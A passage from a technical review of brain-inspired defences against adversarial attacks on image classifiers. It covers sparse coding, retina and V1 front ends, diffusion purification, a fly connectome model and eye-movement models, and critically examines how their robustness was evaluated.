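Here τ sets the speed, and a unit becomes active only when its state exceeds the threshold λ. The term Φᵀx drives each unit according to how well its feature matches the image. The last term inhibits each unit in proportion to how active the other units are and how similar their features are to its own.

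Suppose an image has two pixels and the dictionary has two features, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with an overlap of 0.8. The threshold is 0.1, and an active unit's activity is its state minus the threshold. Without competition, the image (1, 0) would give the units activities of 0.9 and 0.7. With competition, the first unit inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This leaves the second unit with a state of 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the final activities are 0.9 and 0.

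Competition between the units can remove a small perturbation and amplify a slightly larger one. If an attacker raises the second pixel by less than about 0.033, the second unit stays silent and the code does not change. Above that, the second unit becomes active and inhibits the first, and the code changes about 2.1 times as fast as the pixel. With an overlap of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the code would change about ten times as fast as the pixel once both units were active.

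A geometric argument for robustness starts from all the images that produce the same response in one unit. Without competition between units, these images form a flat surface, because changing an image at right angles to the unit's feature doesn't affect the response. Competition bends the surface outward in the direction of the feature, because the image must contain more of that feature to offset inhibition from other units. The most efficient attack on a unit changes the image at right angles to this surface. When the surface is bent, such attacks tend to line up with the unit's preferred feature, and perceptually irrelevant changes are less likely to fool the unit.

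This argument is about single units, but a classifier uses the whole code. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Luther and Seung, 2022) shows that whole codes can be quite unstable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar known example, did worse on sparse codes than on the original images. Luther and Seung trace the instability to combinations of active features that nearly cancel out, such as when one of two overlapping features becomes more active and the other less. With enough labelled examples, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on pixels, but no better than on the output of a random feedforward network.

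### A model retina with top-down feedback

Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, combined sparse coding with a detailed model of the retina and top-down feedback. The retina converts the image into noisy electrical spikes, which the model adds up over 128 milliseconds. Layers of sparse coding then process the result. Each higher layer reconstructs the state of the layer below, and the error in this reconstruction

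r = u_lower − Φ_higher a_higher

inhibits the lower layer. Activity that the higher layer cannot explain therefore dies down. A second kind of feedback adds the higher layer's reconstruction to the lower layer's input.

The inhibitory feedback comes from earlier work by members of the same group. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) illustrates it with a handwritten character that could be a B or a 13. When the network also received a printed 13, its representation of the handwriting shifted towards 13. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning* (2018) gives the example of a high-level "dog" unit that inhibits cat-like features lower down. As in CNN-F, such feedback could also reinforce a wrong first guess.

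Kim and colleagues found that this effect can be strong on MNIST. With moderate feedback, their network made untidy digits look more standard. When they activated the units for "5" or "8" by hand and increased the feedback, the network produced that digit from an ambiguous image.

For the attack test, they computed PGD perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs using an ordinary ResNet50 classifier. They passed the attacked images through their model and classified the output. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

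| Processing before classification | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 9.5 |
| Total variation minimisation (a smoothing method) | 40.8 | 25.3 |
| Retina | 46.8 | 30.2 |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8 | 35.4 |
| Retina, sparse coding and top-down feedback | 48.2 | 35.7 |

The retina provides most of the gain. Sparse coding adds 5.2 points and top-down feedback adds 0.3, or three images out of 1,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that feedback had no significant effect on these figures but still describe it as fundamental to human perception.

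Their conclusion that the model's output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples" is much too strong. The attack was a transfer attack, since it did not account for the retina, the sparse coding or the feedback. It was also weak, because it left the undefended network at 9.5%. The paper gives no perturbation budget. A white-box attacker would average over the retina's noise and, if necessary, use BPDA to get gradients past the spikes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether lateral competition protects against an attacker who knows about it.

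### Denoised Internal Models

*Denoised Internal Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) returns to one network per digit but drops the search. The model, DIM, first passes the image through a denoiser, which stands in for the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. Ten autoencoders then process the result. Each has learned to reproduce its own digit and to output a black image for any other, and DIM picks the digit whose autoencoder gives the brightest output. DIM is much faster than ABS, which can take several seconds per image.

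Liu and colleagues tested DIM only on MNIST, with 42 attacks from Foolbox, a standard software package. Thirteen of the L2 attacks were weak. They were mostly random noise and changes of contrast, and even an undefended CNN kept at least 98% accuracy against them. None of the 42 attacks was designed for DIM.

An image counted as correct only if it survived every attack under a given norm. By this measure, DIM's accuracy was 66% under L2 but 8% under L∞. PGD alone would have given a misleading L∞ accuracy of 85%, while the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between right and wrong answers, reduced accuracy to 9%.

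A version that rounds pixels to black or white scored 78% under L∞ and 45% under L2. Liu and colleagues claim the best overall robustness because 45%, its lowest score across the norms, is slightly above the 41% for binary ABS. Rounding again explains much of the L∞ result, since an ordinary CNN with rounded inputs scored 69%. In the same tests, ABS scored 83% under L2 and 3% under L∞, close to the original results.

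### Diffusion models as classifiers and as filters

Diffusion models, which power many image generators, apply the same idea to more varied images. They learn to predict the noise in a noisy image. To classify an image, a user adds noise to it, runs the model once for each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest prediction error. This closely resembles ABS, but uses the error in the predicted noise instead of the reconstruction error. The label usually changes the error only slightly, as the calculation by Fetaya and colleagues would suggest, so the user has to average over many draws of noise. An attacker has to do the same, so testing the classifier thoroughly against attacks takes a lot of computation.

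The other use is purification, in which the diffusion model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The defender mixes the image x with random noise n,

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

where ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and ideally removes the perturbation with it.

The noise alone can't hide the perturbation. In the linear example from the introduction, an attack of 8/255 shifts the score by 9.6, but random noise eight times as large per pixel typically shifts it by only 1.4. The protection has to come from what the model has learned about natural images.

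In practice, purification rarely recovers the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that it mostly weakens perturbations by smoothing them into consistent directions. Schott and colleagues had already argued that such filters leave the classifier behind them as easy to fool as before.

Purifiers can also defeat an attack without being robust to a better one. BPDA with the identity function works well against simple filters such as JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that diffusion models change even clean images too much for this approximation to work well. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences because of masked gradients. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second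 equation backwards in time, can also overstate robust accuracy.

The current standard attack is PGD with gradients averaged over repeated random runs. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, with 20 random runs per step, but computes its gradients through a substitute for the full process. *AMRM-Pure* uses a stricter test, with the same 200 steps and 20 runs but exact gradients.

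Accuracy drops sharply when the attack has usable gradients, as it did for the denoising purifier that Croce and colleagues re-examined. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on another diffusion purifier. The first, which relied on a U-Net (a network that turns one image into another), left accuracy at 69% because it did not produce useful gradients. The second ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. Over the last 50 steps, the system still classified an average of 28.1% of them correctly, with a low of 21.9%. Given its clean accuracy of 70.7%, the average corresponds to about 19.9% of all images. The test took two days on two large graphics processors. With only 64 images, the 28.1% could be off by about 11 points in either direction.

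## Networks built from measured anatomy: a simulated V1 and the fly visual system

Most networks that use feedback, settling or reconstruction learn their connections from scratch. Some researchers instead build measurements of real brains into a network and let training set the rest. The two main examples are a simulated primary visual cortex, with filters that match recordings from monkey cortex, and a model of the fly's visual system, with wiring traced from a fly's brain. Neither relies much on top-down feedback, so they are a test of whether other kinds of biological detail make a network robust.

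### A correlation across thirty networks

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 existing networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise. They then attacked each network with PGD under three norms, with budgets of 1/1020 for L∞, 0.15 for L2, and 40 for L1, where the budget caps the sum of all the changes.

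Among 30 networks, those that predicted V1 better kept more of their accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The three with adversarial training matched V1 better than any of the others, and without them the correlation was 0.73. When the attack budget was four times as large, the correlation across all 30 was 0.82.

An L∞ budget of 1/1020 lets each pixel value change by at most a quarter of one brightness level, 32 times less than the usual 8/255. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round away the perturbation. Dapello and colleagues chose such small budgets so that undefended networks would differ in accuracy.

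The correlation does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, because robustness could equally produce the resemblance. Adversarial training improved the match to V1 although nobody designed it to. To test whether the resemblance produces robustness, the team built networks to resemble V1 and measured how robust they were.

### Inside the simulated V1

VOneNet replaces the first layers of an ordinary CNN with a fixed model of V1 called the VOneBlock. The block's three stages are filters, two kinds of cell, and noise.

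The filters are Gabor filters, patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges:

G(u, v) = exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) · cos(2πfu + φ)

Here u and v are the distances across and along the stripes, σᵤ and σᵥ set the size of the patch, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, sizes and frequencies at random from distributions measured in primates, and kept the filters fixed during training.

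Half of the 512 channels are simple cells, which pass the filter's output through a ReLU. The other half are complex cells, which combine the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If stripes in the image produce an output of cos θ from one filter, they produce sin θ from the other, and the squares add up to 1. A complex cell therefore responds to stripes of the right width and direction regardless of their exact position.

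The noise imitates the variability of real neurons. A neuron's spike count varies between repeated showings of the same picture, with a variance roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock scales its activity so that the average response is 0.324 spikes, as in monkey V1 over 25 milliseconds, then adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to each unit's activity. For an average unit, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response. Later layers can still recognise the object because they pool about 1.6 million units. The noise stays on during both training and use.

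### White-box tests on ImageNet

Dapello and colleagues put the VOneBlock in front of three networks and trained the remaining layers as usual. They attacked each complete network with PGD at the budgets above and at four times those budgets, so the largest L∞ budget was 1/255.

They took several steps to keep the noise from misleading the attack. They wrote each noisy activation as a fixed function of the image and a separate random number, so that gradients could pass through it, and averaged the gradient over ten noise samples at every step. They also checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that larger allowed perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to 0%. They tested their defence better than most designers tested theirs at the time.

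The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet50 and three defended versions of it. The third row is for a network trained on adversarial noise and on photographs redrawn in artistic styles.

| Network | Clean | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
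| ResNet50 with VOneBlock | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The VOneBlock raises white-box accuracy by almost 35 points and lowers clean accuracy by only four, without requiring attacks during training. But the claim that it outperforms the best existing methods depends on averaging the two right-hand columns, since another network leads in each. The claim also depends on the small attack budgets, because the adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes at least four times as large as any in the L∞ test.

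### Filters or noise?

Dapello and colleagues removed or altered one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network each time. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the full model, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from primate data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
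| No fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without the noise, white-box accuracy is 20.5%, only about four points above plain ResNet50, so the filters and cells contribute little on their own. Basing the filter properties on primate measurements made no detectable difference to white-box robustness, but it may matter more for common image corruptions. Barbulescu and Marques (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared evenly drawn filters with filters drawn from the primate distributions and concluded that a precise match is the key to robustness against these corruptions.

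The result also weakens the argument from the correlation between V1 match and robustness, because VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well but differ by 30 points under attack. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the relationship as far from resolved.

Noise alone is not enough either. Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain on attacks and corruptions combined, so the V1 features more than doubled what the noise contributed. Dropout and feedback interacted similarly in the networks of Greco and colleagues.

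To test whether the noise was simply disrupting the attack, the team trained VOneNet with noise, then switched it off during both the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy. Random gradients cannot explain the remaining gain, because the network was no longer random. Training with noise had apparently made the later layers rely on more robust features.

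### Why noise hides small attacks and not large ones

A year later, an overlapping team looked for the mechanism (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*). They recorded the VOneBlock's output many times for the same clean image and for attacked versions of it, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. The classifier often failed at small attack budgets because the sets overlapped. At larger budgets the sets separated, and the network's accuracy under attack fell.

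Noise can hide an attack only while the attack's combined effect across units is small. If units have an average response of 0.324 and noise of 0.57, and an attack raises each response by 0.1, an observer who sees one unit can guess whether the image was attacked with about 54% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 81% with 100 units and 99.7% with 1,000. This happens because the noise is independent in each unit and partly cancels when a later layer adds the units up, while the attacker's changes all push in the same direction.

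More noise hides larger attacks but also makes different classes overlap. In a small CIFAR-10 version of the model, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, while accuracy under attack depended on the noise in a more complicated way. In a similar network for recognising spoken words, robustness peaked at an intermediate noise level.

Training with noise also made the speech network more robust, even when the noise was switched off for testing. Leaving the noise on during testing improved robustness further.

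The exact form of the noise seems unimportant. Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit, scaled to match the average in the VOneBlock, performed about as well as noise that grows with each unit's activity. The useful biological feature may therefore be the large amount of noise rather than its resemblance to spiking.

Adversarial training keeps a network's responses to slightly altered versions of an image close together as they pass through the layers, whereas in VOneNets and ordinary networks the responses spread apart.

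### VOneNet at the standard budget

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock in front of a small three-layer CNN on CIFAR-10, using attacks with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. They also replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of mathematically derived filters at several scales that uses no neural data.

| First stage | Noise | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
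|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Scaled to neurons | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 model | Gaussian, 0.35 | 63.01% | 0.01% | 7.22% |
| V1 model | None | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary CNN, adversarial training | None | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

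Under attack at this budget, the V1 model classifies at most 9.47% of images correctly. This is probably a real effect, since the ordinary CNN gets none right, but adversarial training does far better. Wavelet filters with a little noise do twice as well as the V1 model at nearly the same clean accuracy. Without noise, neither set of filters protects the network.

AutoAttack gives misleading results here. The noisy V1 model keeps almost three times as much accuracy under AutoAttack as under plain PGD. On the AutoAttack figures alone, the V1 model beats adversarial training, but taking the lower figure in each row reverses the order, with 9.47% for the V1 model and 26.18% for adversarial training. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that such results can arise because AutoAttack, when it detects a randomised defence, only prints an easily missed warning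 that suggests using a different version.

Su and Kempe found that replacing the V1 model's noise with plain Gaussian noise removed its robustness, and they conclude that the model needs every one of its carefully tuned parts. A simpler explanation is that the Gaussian noise was probably too weak relative to the V1 model's activity. At its strongest, it lowered the V1 model's clean accuracy by only about one point, but lowered the wavelet model's by 40. This explanation would also reconcile their result with the 2021 finding that Gaussian noise of matched strength works as well.

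The wavelet figures are also upper bounds. Twenty steps of PGD is a modest attack on a noisy network, and an attack that averaged more gradients might lower the figures.

### Four brain-inspired models under one attack

In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked VOneNet and three other models in the same way, using Auto-PGD and the methods of Athalye and colleagues at L∞ budgets from 0.25/255 to 8/255. Of the other three, one was CNN-F, one imitated the retina's uneven sampling of an image, and one had learned to match recordings from mouse V1. They tested VOneNet on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

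Robust accuracy was at least 3% lower than the models' designers had reported, with a particularly large gap for CNN-F. At the small perturbation budgets, the brain-inspired models were comparable to adversarially trained versions of the same networks, or sometimes better, but they fell behind at 4/255 and 8/255. VOneNet's good results near 1/255 and poor results at 8/255 fit this wider pattern.

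Machiraju and colleagues also claim that these models handle common corruptions such as fog and blur better than adversarially trained models do. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary version | Adversarial training at 4/255 | Brain-inspired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 66.90 | 75.41 | 75.47 |
| CNN-F | 67.53 | 76.87 | 77.93 |
| Mouse V1 | 72.28 | 79.95 | 70.64 |
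| VOneNet | 38.11 | 31.08 | 38.20 |

Only VOneNet clearly beats adversarial training, but it does no better than the undefended network. The mouse model does worse than both its comparison networks. CNN-F improves on its ordinary version by 10.4 points, which Machiraju and colleagues take as evidence that feedback is essential for handling corruptions. But retinal sampling gains 8.6 points without feedback, and the two models use different base networks.

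### A filter modelled on the retina

VOneNet has no detailed model of the stages before the cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to them. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, concentrate on one feature of the retina. Gap junctions are direct electrical links between neighbouring cells. In the model, each pixel drives one light-sensitive cell, whose voltage V follows

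C dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E) + Σⱼ g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here C is the cell's capacitance, I is the current that the light produces, g_L(V − E) is the leak current, and the sum runs over the cell's neighbours. Current flows from cells with a higher voltage to cells with a lower one, which smooths the image. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the peak voltages become the input to an ordinary CNN.

The tests attacked greyscale CIFAR-10 images with FGSM at 0.015 and with 30 steps of PGD at 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255. With the filter, three networks had 44% to 68% accuracy under PGD. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised this to 69–85%.

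Yue and colleagues computed the adversarial images without the filter and only then filtered them, so these high scores did not come from a fair attack. Another reason for doubt is that ResNet50, after training with noisy pixels, scored higher under PGD (83.09%) than under FGSM (75.71%), although PGD had 30 steps and twice the budget.

Yue and colleagues tested their filter by rewriting it as a recurrent network of 600 steps and taking gradients through it. FGSM and PGD then succeeded, and the adversarial noise resembled noise made for an unprotected network. They conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. They also suggest that the visual system may benefit from this, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need that feedback, because a model of the retina like theirs is enough.

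A front end can mask gradients even when it is easy to differentiate. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes a convolutional front end that does this without reducing clean accuracy. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few per cent, but a variant of BPDA almost always succeeded.

### A fly's wiring and an approaching object

A model can copy the anatomy of a fly's visual system far more completely, because researchers have mapped it synapse by synapse in what is called a connectome. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this wiring makes a network robust.

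The FlyNet model has 45,669 neurons of 65 types and 1.51 million connections. The connectome fixes which neurons connect and how many synapses link them. Training on an animated film sets only 734 parameters, such as how quickly each cell type responds, so that the network can estimate motion across the image. FlyNet has some recurrence, but most of its signals travel forwards, and most of its connections are short.

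The network must predict at each moment whether an approaching sphere or cube will hit or miss, a task that matters to a fly. A small decoder makes this prediction from the activity of T4 and T5 cells, which detect moving edges.

The attacker changes the pattern painted on the object, not the pixels of each video frame. A 3D renderer makes the pattern grow and move with the object, and lets gradients flow from the network's decision back to the pattern. The attacker starts with a plain black object and tries to make the network fail to detect a collision.

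These perturbations need not be subtle. The budgets limit changes to u, a transformed brightness value, and brightness itself is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A change of 10 in u, one of the L∞ budgets tested, can take a point from 0.7% of full brightness to 99.3%. The experiment measures how easily a painted pattern can defeat the network, whether or not a person would notice the pattern.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared FlyNet with several other networks:

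- CTRNN follows the same equations and links the same types of cell, but learns its own connection strengths and has about five times as many connections.
- sCTRNN is a version of CTRNN pruned to the same number of connections as FlyNet.
- Small feedforward CNNs see two, five or ten video frames, and one of them also averages information over the whole image.
- RAFT is a much larger network for estimating motion, which refines its estimate over repeated steps.

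The attacks were 100-step PGD, Carlini–Wagner, transfer attacks, and natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates a gradient by trying random changes. The scores in the table are accuracies averaged over the range of budgets, so 1 would mean no attack succeeded. The last column gives the computation per decision in billions of operations.

| Network | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
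| FlyNet | 0.379 | 0.569 | 0.186 |
| sCTRNN | 0.616 | 0.675 | 0.183 |
| CTRNN | 0.537 | 0.658 | 0.783 |
| CNN, two frames | 0.385 | 0.592 | 78.8 |
| CNN with whole-image averaging | 0.306 | 0.571 | 78.8 |
| RAFT, 12 steps | 0.766 | 0.793 | 27,402 |

FlyNet did about as well as the small CNNs and worse than both networks with learned wiring. Of those three networks, it was the least robust under every adversarial attack, including NES, which does not use the network's gradients. Its low scores are therefore unlikely to be due only to gradients that are easier for attacks to use.

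It coped much better with common video corruptions such as flicker, shaking, fog and random noise. FlyNet, CTRNN and sCTRNN all scored at least 0.87 on each. Their units respond gradually, which averages out disturbances that change from frame to frame but not a fixed adversarial pattern. More video frames also helped the feedforward CNN with every common corruption.

FlyNet's clearest advantage is that it takes little compute, but sCTRNN, which has equally few connections wired differently, takes just as little and is usually more robust. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the wiring, because sCTRNN has about 1.5 million trained parameters and FlyNet has only 734. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each design.

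### The same weakness as a visual illusion

The fly model is more useful for explaining why an attack works. Flies and humans both experience the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern that swaps black and white between frames seems to move backwards. FlyNet makes the same error. When the approaching object's contrast flipped, its predicted probability of a hit dropped sharply, then recovered.

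A classic model of motion detection explains the illusion. It compares an inner point i of the image with a neighbouring point j further from the centre:

g = average of [ Cᵢ(t − τ)·Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ)·Cᵢ(t) ]

C is the contrast at a point and τ is a short delay. Suppose a bright spot with contrast 1 moves from i to j against a background with contrast 0. Then g = 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, which signals outward motion, as when an object approaches. If the spot turns dark on the way, its contrast at j is −1 and g = −1, which signals inward motion.

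Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that their adversarial patterns also pushed g towards the values that reverse-phi produces. They then designed patterns to minimise g, without using the network. These lowered the predicted probability of a hit to about 0.3, while patterns that maximised g kept it above 0.8. An attacker who knows only how flies detect motion can therefore fool the model.

They also ruled out that FlyNet fails merely because the patterns are unfamiliar. Starting from a pattern that fooled the network, they searched for the nearest pattern that restored the right answer. The new pattern was just as unlike the training patterns, yet the network's estimates of position and speed recovered.

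The attack only partly resembles the illusion. Across the T4 and T5 cells, responses to reverse-phi correlated at 0.874 with responses to the adversarial pattern, 0.864 with those to the restored pattern and 0.834 with those to the original. The differences are statistically reliable but small. Nobody has yet shown the adversarial patterns to real flies, which would be the natural next experiment.

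### Does RAFT become more robust with more steps?

RAFT allows a direct test of recurrence because the same network can run for 1, 6 or 12 steps. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also trained a version called hexRAFT, which receives the same coarse, hexagonally sampled image as FlyNet.

| Steps | RAFT, PGD L2 | RAFT, PGD L∞ | hexRAFT, PGD L2 | hexRAFT, PGD L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
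| 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 | 0.516 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

In the original RAFT, increasing the number of steps from one to six had little effect on robustness, but increasing it from six to twelve had a larger effect. Consistent with this, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no pattern that made the 12-step version wrong on at least 80% of frames. In hexRAFT, extra steps had no consistent effect.

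Garcia-Duran and colleagues conclude that recurrence improves RAFT's robustness to white-box attacks. Real robustness should usually also make the 12-step version harder to fool with attacks that don't use RAFT's gradients, but it was not measurably harder to fool with these. Under NES, the score was 0.784 with one step and 0.803 with twelve, a difference within the margins of error. Under L∞ transfer attacks, it was 0.744 with six steps and 0.741 with twelve.

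The NES result alone would not be conclusive, because the attack was weak. It searched for a pattern of 16,384 brightness values using 100 steps of 15 samples each, which may be too few to detect a modest gain.

Patterns made for other networks left the 12-step RAFT with a score of 0.741, while patterns made with full access to it left 0.793. When transferred patterns do more damage than those made with full access, it is a standard sign of gradient masking. The six-step RAFT did not show this sign, because PGD was the stronger attack there. If the scores cover the same budgets, counting the transferred patterns reduces the L∞ gain of twelve steps over six from 0.090 to at most 0.038.

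Masking therefore probably explains much of the gain, though perhaps not all of it. The 12-step version was also the most robust of the three to flicker and to noise on the frames, which don't use gradients, but it was the most vulnerable to fog and shaking. A better test would start the attack on the 12-step version from patterns that fool the 6-step version, check that gradients pass through every part of each step, and give NES many more samples.

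Even a confirmed gain would be weak evidence about the fly, because RAFT refines its estimate repeatedly on the same pair of frames, whereas FlyNet updates its activity only once per frame.

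## Eye movements and multiple resolutions: the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

VOneNet receives the whole picture at once, equally sharp everywhere. The human retina samples the point a person is looking at densely and the surroundings coarsely, and the eyes keep moving, so the brain receives a series of different views of the same object. This might make an attack harder, because a single perturbation has to work in every view.

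### Five fixed glances

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, built two classifiers that process an image from five fixed points and average the class scores. The retinal model resamples the image around each point, densely near the point and sparsely further out. The cortical model imitates the range of scales at which V1 neurons respond. It cuts out four squares around each point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, shrinks them all to 40 × 40 pixels, and processes each in its own branch of the network. As a control, a third network averaged its scores over five plain crops.

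The attack was mainly five-step PGD, with some 20-step runs, and its gradients passed through the sampling. At budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, the two models were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best control. At larger budgets the advantage mostly disappeared. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the retinal model scored 84.0% at a budget of 0.005, 23.6% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05. The scoring was lenient, because the attack counted as successful only if it pushed the true class out of the model's top three. With ten classes, three random guesses would include the right one 30% of the time.

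The gains at small budgets are probably real. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and PGD run directly on the retinal model did far more than a transfer attack. In a targeted test at a budget of 0.005, the model kept 56% accuracy under direct PGD and 93% under the transfer attack. An attack using BPDA was also weaker than PGD with the model's own gradients.

The unevenness of the sampling seems to matter. When Reddy and colleagues sampled the image coarsely but evenly and then enlarged it, the network was less robust than the best control. They suggest that uneven sampling makes a network rely on larger features, which small perturbations affect less. Combining the retinal and cortical models gave no further gain.

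### A network that chooses where to look

That experiment used the same five points for every image. In *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the network selects its own points. One part of the model scans a low-resolution copy of the image and picks the next point to look at, avoiding places it has already visited. A second part takes a retina-like sample around that point, and a recurrent unit combines the sample with information from earlier glances. The model gives an answer after every glance.

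The retina-like sample follows the formula

e = (N/2) · sinh(2bρ/N) / sinh(bn/N)

Here ρ is a sample's distance from the centre of the small retinal image, and e is its distance from the fixation point in the original image. N and n are the widths of the original and retinal images, and b sets how uneven the sampling is. With N = 224, n = 64 and b = 12, neighbouring samples are about 0.8 pixels apart at the fixation point and 11 pixels apart at the edge.

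Choi and colleagues attacked the model with 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They included all of the first twelve glances in the attack, and averaged each gradient over 40 random draws because the model adds noise to its fixation points. They compared retinal sampling with versions that cropped one or two squares around each point. The table gives the attacker's success rate in per cent, counting any wrong answer as a success.

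| Model | Budget 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward CNN | 90.1 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Glances, one crop | 64.4 | 82.1 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Glances, two crops | 51.0 | 71.5 | 90.9 | 96.7 |
| Glances, retinal sampling | 28.7 | 43.1 | 65.5 | 79.2 |

Retinal sampling clearly improves robustness, but the largest perturbation budget in the table is less than 2/255. In a further test on 100 images, PGD with a budget of 0.02 fooled the retinal model every time. An adversarially trained feedforward CNN was more robust than any of the glance models in the targeted test. The retinal model's robustness also came with lower accuracy on clean images, 75.56% compared with 81.75% for the ordinary feedforward CNN. FGSM and SPSA were weaker than PGD, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

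The model may also correct itself when it takes more glances. The success of a targeted attack on the retinal model fell over the first twelve glances and kept falling up to the twenty-fourth, while on the other models it stayed level or rose.

The later part of this improvement is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker optimised the attack against only the first twelve glances. From the thirteenth onwards, the model was looking at places that the attack had not taken into account. CNN-F's extra iterations have a similar problem. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that more glances are likely to help if the attacker doesn't know where the model will look next, but an attacker who expects 24 glances can optimise against all of them.

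The fall during the first twelve glances is better evidence, but the attack gave an early wrong answer as much weight as the final one. A fairer test would compute a new attack for each number of glances, targeting only the last answer.

Choi and colleagues did find a plausible reason why perturbations carry over poorly between fixation points. Moving a retinal view warps the whole image, whereas moving a cropped view slightly only shifts its contents, and a convolutional network responds to shifted contents in much the same way. Perturbations made for one fixation point therefore fooled the retinal model only in a small area around that point.

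### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The claims for both glance models were modest and concerned small perturbation budgets. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a much larger claim. At the standard budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training, it reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, where the best model on RobustBench had 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the reported figures to about 78% and 51%.

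Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina. People therefore classify a stream of slightly different views, whereas a standard network learns to label a single sharp, still picture. The defence imitates this stream by giving the network several views at once.

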